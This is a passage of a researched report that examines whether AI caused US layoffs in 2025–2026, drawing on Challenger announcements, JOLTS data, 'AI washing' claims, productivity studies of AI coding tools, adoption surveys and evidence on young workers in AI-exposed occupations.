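Total announced cuts fell by 41 percent over the same period, from 1,170,821 to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. More than half of the drop came from government, because the mass dismissals of federal workers in early 2025 did not happen again. Outside government, announced cuts still fell by between a fifth and a quarter. So employers were blaming AI for more cuts while announcing fewer overall. Some may have started to call ordinary layoffs AI layoffs, and the other categories fell by enough to hide a good deal of relabeling. But the totals would look the same if AI had begun to eliminate jobs while other causes of layoffs eased.

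The mix of employers announcing cuts also changed between May and November. Technology companies announced 38,242 of May's 97,006 cuts. In November, consumer goods companies announced the most, with 16,807, and insurers announced 5,711, more than in any other month on record, including November 2008. Andy Challenger said the companies citing AI now included such firms, and that they were "tying AI and automation to long-term plans" (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

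### AI cuts as a share of all US layoffs

Most US layoffs never lead to an announcement that Challenger would count. The official figure comes from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of about 21,000 workplaces how many people they hired and how many left. The bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) puts layoffs and discharges in October 2026 at 1.6 million, 324,000 fewer than a year earlier. The total for January to October is about 17.2 million, based on that summary and on earlier months' figures from FRED's *Layoffs and Discharges* (2026), YCharts' *US Layoffs and Discharges* (2026) and the bureau's own tables. Some of these monthly figures are first estimates, so the total could be slightly off.

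In those ten months, employers blamed AI for 121,401 announced cuts, equal to 0.7 percent of the 17.2 million layoffs. In 2025, AI cuts equaled 0.26 percent of the 21.2 million layoffs in FRED's data. Even in May, the record month, they equaled 2.2 percent of all layoffs.

The two counts measure slightly different things. In *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey JUNE 2026* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics includes people fired for misconduct or poor work, and seasonal workers whose season has ended, in layoffs and discharges. AI has nothing to do with most of those, so 0.7 percent understates its share of the layoffs it could have caused. But Challenger's figure includes jobs that will not be cut for years, which inflates the share. Announcements and layoffs can also happen at different times, even within one industry. In October, when employers announced almost no AI cuts, layoffs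 in the information sector, which includes software publishers, rose by 25,000, possibly because companies were carrying out earlier plans. Poleg's *Layoffs, trailing 12 months* (2026) also finds that total layoffs have been fairly stable and that the information sector is unusual.

All the cuts Challenger counted from January to October, for every reason, equal only 3.6 percent of the layoffs in JOLTS. Nobody asked the employers behind the other 96 percent whether AI played a part. Applying Challenger's AI share of about 20 percent to those layoffs would give more than three million AI layoffs. That estimate is not believable, because technology companies make up far more of Challenger's list than of the economy. Still, if a small accounting firm dismisses two bookkeepers after buying AI software, the dismissals appear in JOLTS as ordinary layoffs.

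The comparison shows that AI would account for a very small part of the ordinary turnover of American jobs, even if every employer that blamed AI was telling the truth and every announced cut took place at once. This fits the 4 percent unemployment rate that Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported for November.

### What "because of AI" can mean

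An employer that blames job cuts on AI may mean that AI now does the work, that it expects AI to do the work later, or that it wants to spend the money on AI. It may also be using AI as cover for cuts made mostly for other reasons. Challenger's AI category combines all four explanations, as do most headlines.

Salesforce, the business software company, made one of the plainest claims that AI was already replacing workers. *The AI Layoff Trap*, a 2026 economics paper, cites a September 2025 CNBC headline in which the company's chief executive confirms 4,000 layoffs "because I need less heads" with AI. The paper does not investigate the case. Admitting to direct replacement is not flattering to an employer, but Salesforce sells AI agents to other businesses, so the statement was also good advertising.

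An outsider would need to know which work the dismissed people did, and whether the company still gets it done, to check such a claim. Human Resources Director suggests a similar test when it says that if a company cannot name the work its plan redesigns, the plan "looks a lot like plain cost cutting". Block, which dismissed about 40 percent of its staff in February and blamed only AI, does badly on this test. The explanation Shibu quotes from its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, is about putting "intelligence at the core of everything we do" and does not mention any tasks.

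**AI is expected to do the work.** Standard Chartered's job cuts mostly fit this description. Its chief executive spoke as if technology were already replacing people, but the bank will take four years to make the cuts, so it is relying heavily on what AI will be able to do by 2030. Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, announced in November 2026 that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and CFi.CN reports that it intends to do this through automation. That range is wide enough to suggest that the company does not know how much of the work it will be able to automate. CFi.CN also reports that the insurer Allstate was planning to reduce its staff as part of an AI efficiency program.

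Procter & Gamble's plan probably also explains much of the jump in Challenger's November figures. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later. If the plan does explain the jump, a large part of the apparent surge in AI layoffs came from cuts that one company planned to make over the next four years.

A company that cuts jobs in anticipation of AI will have to hire again or let the work suffer if the technology turns out worse than it hoped. An expert quoted by Quartz described such cuts as based on "speculative future capabilities" and distinguished them from a real change in how a company operates. The distinction makes little difference to workers, who lose their jobs in both cases.

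Meta's technology chief linked the company's nearly 8,000 layoffs in May 2026 to AI agents. But The Next Web's *Big Tech spent two years warning AI would take your job* reports that Mark Zuckerberg admitted capital spending, not AI productivity, had driven the cuts. Meta planned to spend at least $125 billion on AI that year, according to Axios, or $145 billion, according to Shibu, mostly on data centers and chips.

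The layoffs could pay for only a small part of Meta's data centers. Even at a generous $500,000 a year for each of the 8,000 people, Meta would save $4 billion a year, less than 3 percent of the $145 billion. The cuts may have reassured investors that the company was watching its costs.

Other companies said openly that they were moving money to AI. Atlassian, which makes project management software, cut about 1,600 jobs in March. Its chief executive said this was "to self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales" and to strengthen the company's finances. Cisco, which makes network equipment, announced up to 4,000 layoffs in May while redirecting investment into AI-focused roles. Both explanations could be true even if AI can't do any of the lost jobs. Andy Challenger made the same point about technology companies in his firm's April report, saying that the money for workers' jobs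 was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the workers.

**AI is a cover.** Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?* explains that the term "AI washing" first described companies that falsely claimed to use AI, and that people only later applied it to layoffs. A company worries its shareholders if it admits that it hired too many people or that its sales are weak, but the same layoffs look like progress if it says that AI has made it more efficient. The research firm Oxford Economics argued in January 2026 that blaming AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" and that firms did not appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale, according to Fortune (2026).

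Oxford Economics based this partly on how few cuts employers blamed on AI. Its comparison for the first 11 months of 2025 showed 55,000 cuts blamed on AI and 245,000 on market and economic conditions (Allwork.Space, 2026). In the first five months of 2026, however, AI led with 87,714 cuts, against 69,645 for market conditions. The firm also relied on a judgment about motives, which it introduced with the words "we suspect".

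Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts* reports that some economists doubt AI could have caused more than 54,000 layoffs in 2025, because companies blamed tariffs for fewer than 8,000 that year, despite large tariff increases. This comparison is a reasonable ground for doubting the total, but it doesn't show that any particular company lied.

The most direct evidence is a survey of managers by Resume.org, reported by People Managing People. In it, 17 percent said their companies blamed AI for layoffs when money was the real reason, and another 42 percent said they "somewhat" did so. Together that is nearly six in ten, but "somewhat" could describe a company that had both reasons and mentioned the more flattering one first, so 17 percent is the safer number. Resume.org, a website for job seekers, also has an interest in publicity. The scholarly literature adds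 little so far. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) defines AI washing but relies on news reports for its extent. It also reports Altman as saying that executives "frequently" use AI as a cover, which is stronger than the "some" he actually said.

David Shargel of the law firm Bracewell (2026) warned that companies could face "serious repercussions" if financial regulators thought they had misled shareholders by blaming layoffs on AI. He added that employees usually know how much AI their employer uses, so they can tell when that explanation is false.

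### Companies that left AI out

Employers can also understate AI's role in layoffs. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told staff in June 2025 that he expected AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. Amazon announced 16,000 cuts in January 2026, bringing the total since October to more than 30,000. *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon attributed the cuts to reducing bureaucracy. But the Miami Herald's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out CEOs blaming AI for layoffs* reports that Amazon cited "AI efficiency" for the same 16,000, and *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* counts them as AI layoffs.

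Both of Amazon's statements could be true. Companies remove layers of management without AI too, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, gave much the same reason for cutting 1,700 jobs in January, despite strong results. But a manager who expects AI to take over some office work within two years has a good reason to be strict about bureaucracy now. AI may therefore have played a part in Amazon's cuts even though the company denied it, and may not have been the only cause of Block's.

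Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers, on the form they must file before a mass layoff, whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. Employers that say yes must specify whether the technology was AI or something else, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose*. In the first year or so, more than 160 companies filed notices, and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation, the National Law Review reports.

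None of the 160 employers ticked the automation box on New York's layoff form, which is hard to reconcile with companies' public announcements. The form asks only whether automation contributed to the layoffs, not whether it was the main reason, and employers nationally were blaming AI for tens of thousands of cuts in those months. Companies may exaggerate AI's role to investors and be more careful on a government form, which would support Huang. Or they may play AI down on the form. The chief executive of Onwards HR, which sells layoff software, told Bloomberg there was "real reputational risk" in ticking the box, as quoted in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). The form also covers only layoffs in New York, and many of the companies that publicly blamed AI may have dismissed few people there. Reputational risk and the form's limited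 coverage don't easily explain why all 160 employers left the box unticked, but the filings are mainly from 2025, before most of the AI cuts in Challenger's count.

### How much Huang's charge covers

Huang accused executives of AI washing when he said they blame AI "to sound smart," and some of them are very likely guilty of it. His remark about timing would also rule out honest claims that AI had replaced workers before late November 2025. It contradicts Salesforce, which made its claim that September.

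Very few companies were blaming AI for layoffs two years before he spoke. CFi.CN puts the total number of AI cuts since Challenger began tracking them in 2023 at 214,218. Subtracting 2025 and 2026 leaves about 17,000, or 8 percent, for 2023 and 2024 together. If the argument applies to everything announced before December 2025, it covers about 71,700 cuts. That was 59 percent of all the cuts employers had blamed on AI by the end of April 2026, the latest figures available when he spoke, but only 33 percent by the end of November. His argument was much stronger in May than six months later, because most of the AI cuts now date from after he says AI became useful.

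The objection about timing doesn't apply to companies that cut jobs in advance, like Standard Chartered, or to pay for AI, like Meta. Huang made a different criticism of shrinking employers earlier in 2026, when he told Jim Cramer of CNBC that they cut staff "because you're out of imagination", the Miami Herald reports. He was criticizing them for using AI badly, while accepting that AI lets them manage with fewer people.

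When companies lay people off to pay for AI, Nvidia gains directly, because they spend much of the money on its processors. Huang's complaint about excuses does not cover these layoffs, even though AI spending is a reason for them.

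## When AI became useful at work

Huang's objection to companies that blamed AI for layoffs rests on his view that AI did little productive work before late November 2025. Workplace studies partly support that view for programming but contradict it for customer support. Altman thinks the expected job losses haven't happened partly because companies use the models less than they could. Adoption surveys support his claim that uptake has been slow, but the models' own limits also reduced their effect.

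Huang gave Becky Quick a technical reason for his date, in the conversation the Milken Institute published. A model that can generate text can also generate the steps of an argument and the commands that operate other software. Companies used the first ability to build models that reason and the second to build agents, and he called Claude Code the first agent to do really productive work. His date also matches Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which reviewers and programmers regarded as a large advance, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). Claude Code was older, and the programmers in that study were already using it in July 2025.

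### Gains before November 2025

Customer support is the clearest counterexample to Huang's claim. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied about 5,200 support workers at a software company. In 2020 and 2021 the company gave them, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers, so the economists could compare workers who had it with those still waiting for it. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained most. At that rate, an employer could resolve the same number of problems with about 13 percent fewer hours of work, since 1 divided by 1.15 is 0.87. The study does not show that anyone lost a job this way, but it shows that AI was doing productive work in an office about five years before Huang's date, in the occupation Altman described in July 2025 as "totally,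 totally gone".

The early gains were much smaller for programmers. One research team trained software to recognize AI-written code in more than 30 million changes to open-source projects. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* reports that AI's share of new US code rose from 5 percent in 2022 to nearly 30 percent by the end of 2024. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that this raised productivity by only 3.6 percent, with all of the gain going to experienced programmers.

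METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, even found that AI slowed programmers down. Between February and June 2025 it ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers, who chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. In its later account of the trial, METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The trial was small, and programmers who know a project well have less to gain from AI than newcomers do.

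The programmers thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points on average. An executive who asked programmers in early 2025 whether AI was helping would have heard that it was. That executive could then have cut jobs in good faith because of a gain that did not exist, and not blamed AI "to sound smart", as Huang charged.

### The change around the turn of the year

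METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time AI seemed to speed up the work. The returning programmers took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, and the new ones took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so neither result alone is enough to show that AI made a difference.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they might have to do them without AI, and one programmer finished none of the tasks assigned that way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made the trial less attractive to people who preferred to work with AI. The missing tasks were probably the ones on which AI helped most, so METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than it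 measured.

Other evidence from these months also suggests that AI became more useful, although most of it comes from people's own impressions. *AI made developers slower then December happened* (2026) recounts that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the excitement about coding agents exaggerated in October 2025 but was writing of a phase shift by late January. In a survey from February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answer was 2 times for March 2026 and 1.3 times for March 2025. The 2025 figure is suspect because METR's first trial, which covered that month, found that AI slowed programmers down. METR's staff, who know about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

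People were also handing over longer tasks. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), the shift to agents began in earnest at the beginning of 2026. *Agentic AI turns work into delegation* reports that 70 percent of a sample of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than an hour, up from 35 percent in December 2025. A model estimated the task times, and the figures reflect what people asked for, whether or not Codex did it well.

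The study by He and colleagues follows one mid-sized software firm through the whole period. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before adding them. The researchers had records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. To allow for other causes, they used colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months as a comparison group.

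Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the order. Output had risen by about a fifth by July 2025, so most of the increase came later. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and continued to rise with use. After excluding changes that affected the whole company, the researchers put the gain from AI at 46 percent by April 2026. Pull requests had also become larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The share that the company later reversed did not grow. But human reviewers looked at 68 percent of pull requests by the end, down from 89 percent, while AI reviewed 84 percent.

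This timing fits Huang's account fairly well. AI's share of the company's pull requests rose fastest after the release of Opus 4.5 and reached about 90 percent. But the researchers could not tell how much of the gain came from better models and how much from developers' growing experience with AI. When they tested an invented model release in August 2025, they found an effect as large as those of the real releases. If experience accounts for much of the gain, AI became useful at different times in different companies, depending on when their staff began using it seriously.

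The firm was also unusually well suited to AI. It put no limit on what developers could spend on AI, and the researchers treat its results as an upper bound for the industry. Even there, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in newer parts of its software but by only 12 percent in parts begun before 2022, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Banks and insurers, which run a lot of old software, may therefore see smaller gains.

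### More code, few more finished products

A pull request is an intermediate step towards the usable software that customers pay for. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 27 May 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. It measured output at successive stages, from lines of code to releases, the finished versions that people use.

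| Output per developer | Increase after adopting all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 1,600% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The first AI coding tools, which complete a line as the programmer types, raised commits by about 40 percent. Agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. Programmers have had the line-completion tools since 2022, so AI was of some use in coding well before Huang's date, although those tools raised releases by only about 10 percent.

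Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by bottlenecks. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check the code and approve the release, and more code does not make that person faster. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model shows how much this matters. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort at the next stage, give them equal weight, and set both to 1 at the start. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

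output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If AI multiplies the code by 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24 percent, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent. Further gains have to come from making the human stage faster or letting AI do it, as the company studied by He and colleagues did with much of its code review.

New apps multiplied on Apple's App Store and in the store for Google's Chrome browser, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not rise in any of the four marketplaces the economists examined. The new apps may have been poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data also leave out programs that companies write for their own use, where AI could be saving money.

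### How many companies use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at between 17 and 20 percent from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. This supports Altman's remark that the economy was "still very early" in adopting AI. It also shows that the share hardly rose in the months just after Huang's date, though firms already using AI could still use much more of it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

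Poleg's *Data Dashboard*, with figures collected up to 9 August 2026, shows AI use rising with firm size, from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest. This is one reason published adoption rates vary so much. If an insurer with 455 employees uses AI and nine shops with five employees each do not, only 10 percent of the firms use AI, but that one firm employs 91 percent of the workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, calculates the actual rate both ways. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, adds a survey of workers.

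| What the survey counts | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | September 2025 | 10% |
| Firms using AI in any business function | November 2025–January 2026 | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by number of employees | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers using generative AI for their jobs | November 2025 | 41% |

The jump from 10 to 18 percent comes largely from a change in the question. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about use in "any of its business functions", as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, says a business that uses AI only for customer service might have answered no to the old question. Workers report more use than firms partly because many work for large employers and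 partly because some use a chatbot without their employer's knowledge.

Another measure comes from the corporate-card company Ramp, which uses payment records to track which of its customers pay AI suppliers. Its index includes subscriptions that managers have forgotten, but it leaves out free tools, and Ramp's customers are not typical of American businesses. None of these measures shows how much work AI does. A firm where one employee drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as one where AI agents write most of the software.

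A company can get real work from AI and still decide that spending more on it isn't worthwhile, and some heavy users had begun to doubt the value of what they were buying. Axios reported in May 2026 that Uber's chief operating officer found AI costs "harder to justify", weeks after its technology chief had used up his 2026 budget on AI. Microsoft was winding down some of its Claude Code licenses. Fortune attributed this to their cost, although Microsoft also sells a competing product, GitHub Copilot. The company that He and colleagues studied spent a modest amount by comparison, about $19 per pull request in April 2026, but this was more than ten times the figure nine months earlier.

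### Whether the models were far ahead

Low adoption does not prove that the models could have done much more. OpenAI's researchers know the models well and can use them freely, so if slow adoption were the only obstacle, agents there should already have been finishing most of the tasks people gave them.

They were not in the spring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents complete a research task without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results for two lengths of task:

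| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

When Altman spoke in May, agents probably still needed help with most half-day research tasks at his own company. Many tasks in entry-level office jobs are easier than AI research, so agents may have done better there. But the models were still unreliable on longer work, which gave employers a reason beyond inertia to keep their junior staff.

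By October the rates had at least doubled. OpenAI's researchers had also changed the mix of tasks they gave agents, so part of the improvement may come from better choices about what to delegate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Over 21 working days that is about 59 times the monthly Claude Code spending per developer in the study by He and colleagues, and few employers would pay that much to replace a junior analyst.

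By Anthropic's own measure, Claude did most of the task, under human supervision, in 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The Rundown AI reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and thought AI's help probably explained most of the acceleration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

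### What the date implies for layoffs and employment data

Huang's timing argument is therefore strongest for programmers laid off in 2024. AI was writing a good deal of code by then but adding only a few percent to output, so a company that dismissed a fifth of its programmers could hardly have replaced their work with AI. The argument is weak for customer support, where a company could have had real gains from AI years earlier. These studies offer little evidence either way about paralegals, junior analysts and most other office workers, because so many of the studies are about programming.

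Even an accurate date would not rule out cuts that employers made in anticipation of AI or to pay for it. A date that recent would also weaken Huang's reassurance about the future. He asked how people could already be losing jobs when AI had "just arrived", but if it had just arrived, its main effects on employment would still have been ahead. If AI became useful only in late November 2025, employment figures up to May 2026 cover just six months of useful AI. The software firm that set out to double its output needed ten months, with unlimited AI and an order from its leadership. A more cautious employer might try agents in the spring, evaluate them in the autumn and change its hiring plans for 2027. Steady employment figures up to May are good evidence against anyone who claimed that earlier models had already destroyed huge numbers of jobs. They are weak evidence about the effects of the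 models available that spring, and weaker still about those released later in the year.

Altman told the Commonwealth Bank audience that he would be "more concerned" if people were still asking about productivity gains in May 2027, but he did not say what would settle the question. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a clear gain in code written, a weak one in software released and, so far, none in the use of that software. For most companies, revenue or cost per unit of output would be a better test than any of these. Clear productivity gains by May 2027 would be good for OpenAI's sales, but slow adoption could then no longer explain why entry-level office jobs had survived.

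## What employment and payroll records show

Altman never said how many entry-level office jobs he had expected AI to eliminate, so nobody can check exactly whether fewer have disappeared. Employment records show roughly how many have disappeared, but economists disagree about how much of the loss AI caused.

### The jobs report for November 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, down from 4.1 percent in October. Employers' payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs in November, after growing by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, unemployment was 2.4 percent, half a percentage point lower than a year earlier.

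These figures rule out mass unemployment, but the job market was weaker than the falling rate suggests.

| People aged 16 and over | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 163.8 million | 163.6 million |
| Unemployed | 7.8 million | 6.9 million |
| Neither working nor looking for work | 103.1 million | 105.3 million |
| Share working or looking for work | 62.5% | 61.8% |
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |

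Unemployment fell over the year, even though slightly fewer people had jobs, because the number of people neither working nor looking for work rose by 2.2 million. If the share of the population in the labor force had stayed at 62.5 percent, and all the extra people in it had been looking for work, the unemployment rate would have been about 5.1 percent. That is an upper limit, since many of those people will have retired or gone back to college. The report does not link these changes to AI.

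The overall unemployment rate also doesn't show how long people spend looking for work. In November, 28 percent of the unemployed had been out of work for at least 27 weeks. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026), the long-term unemployed make up a larger share of job seekers than before the pandemic in most age and education groups. Graduates are still less likely than others to be long-term unemployed, but the difference is shrinking.

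National job totals are too imprecise to confirm or rule out a small effect of AI. The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimates that AI is costing the United States about 16,000 jobs a month, or 192,000 a year, which is 0.1 percent of the labor force. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has just cut its figure for September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000, a revision more than three times as large as Goldman's monthly estimate.

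### Office jobs and exposed occupations

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. If white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, there would now be about 33.4 million such jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million.

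The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, so the fall of 700,000 is more reliable. That fall began in spring 2023, when few companies were using AI for much. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Their evidence on job postings is more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed.

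The Budget Lab at Yale University looks for AI's effects in the share of workers in each occupation. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that large-scale automation by AI would leave fewer people working in the occupations most at risk, but the researchers found a broadly stable labor market in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. They updated the analysis on 14 October 2026 and still found no connection between their measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

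Yale's result is good evidence against rapid change across the whole workforce, but much weaker evidence about beginners, because the occupational mix does not distinguish workers by age. If accounting firms stop hiring graduates but keep their experienced accountants for longer, the share of accountants in the workforce can stay the same.

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory compared workers in more and less exposed occupations. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but they found "suggestive evidence" that employers had slowed hiring of younger workers in exposed occupations. McCrory repeated both points in his July essay. The report dates from March 2026, so it could cover only the first few months of the coding agents that Huang considers the first useful AI.

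Economists at two regional Federal Reserve banks have since found signs of trouble that are not limited to young workers. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) shows that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks AI is better able to do. Workers in those occupations are not losing their jobs any faster, but they take longer to find new ones. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) similarly finds that the chance of finding work has fallen more for people in highly exposed occupations. Part of the disagreement between Kaymak and Massenkoff and McCrory may arise because Kaymak ranks occupations by what AI could do, while Massenkoff and McCrory also consider how much people actually use it.

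### Young workers on ADP's payrolls

The best-known evidence that entry-level jobs are disappearing comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows full-time employees at a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, between 3.5 and 5 million people in any month. It ranks occupations by AI exposure and divides them into five groups, then compares employment in the two most exposed groups with employment in the other three, separately for each age group.

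Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. The more exposed occupations therefore had about 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had grown as fast as the less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the more exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent.

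Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses, however. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6 percent, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. An invented workforce of 10,000 people, with proportions close to those in the ADP data, shows how young workers can lose ground without much effect on the total:

| Employees | November 2022 | June 2026 |
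|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, more exposed jobs | 570 | 507 |
| Aged 22–25, less exposed jobs | 430 | 473 |
| Other ages | 9,000 | 9,620 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,600 |

The more exposed jobs lose 63 young workers and the less exposed jobs gain 43, so young people hold 20 fewer jobs. Even if all 20 people became unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points.

The 19 percent figure measures how far young people's employment in exposed jobs has fallen behind their employment in other jobs, not the share who lost work. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten move from exposed jobs to other jobs. The numbers are now 90 and 110, so exposed jobs are 18 percent behind, although everyone still has a job. The 11 percent fall is a better guide to how many exposed jobs have gone, but it leaves out any growth that would otherwise have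 taken place.

News reports quoted gaps of 13 and then 16 percent from earlier versions of the paper, which used a different method. Under the current method, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

Employers reduced the number of young workers by hiring fewer of them. Since 2022, the rate at which young people leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay has changed little by comparison. Axios described the same pattern when it reported Amodei's forecast in May 2025, with employers leaving positions empty before they dismiss anyone. Because the reduction came through hiring, little of it appears in layoff counts.

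Employment of young workers fell in occupations where, according to Anthropic's usage data, people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, but was flat or rising where they mainly use it for help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, which is most of what beginners know, and worse at what people learn through years of practice.

### Graduates and new hires in other records

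Government records of employers and their workers show a similar decline. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, groups jobs by industry and state. In the most exposed fifth, statistically adjusted employment of early-career workers fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch, mainly because employers hired fewer people aged 22 to 24. These records are not limited to firms that use ADP. But they classify people by their employer's industry, so a receptionist at a software company counts as highly exposed.

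Tucker found an immediate decline in hiring, which is hard to explain by AI replacing workers. AI was still writing very little code in 2022, and few employers could have replaced new recruits with a chatbot within months. Either companies were acting on what they expected AI to do, or something else was reducing hiring at the same time.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), another Census Bureau working paper, compares new graduates by the subject they studied, so it includes those who never find a job in their field and would be missing from a count of that field's workers. According to the paper, graduates with the most exposed degrees saw their initial employment fall by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

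Researchers disagree about what has happened to the young workers missing from exposed jobs. The Dallas Fed found in January 2026 that fewer people were moving straight into these jobs from outside the workforce, as students do when they graduate. It found little sign that layoffs or slow job searches had caused the fall in employment. Kaymak blames slow job searches, but for the rise in unemployment, so the two explanations can both be right. There is also some evidence of layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), which uses unemployment insurance claims, as suggesting higher layoff rates among college-educated Californians in exposed jobs.

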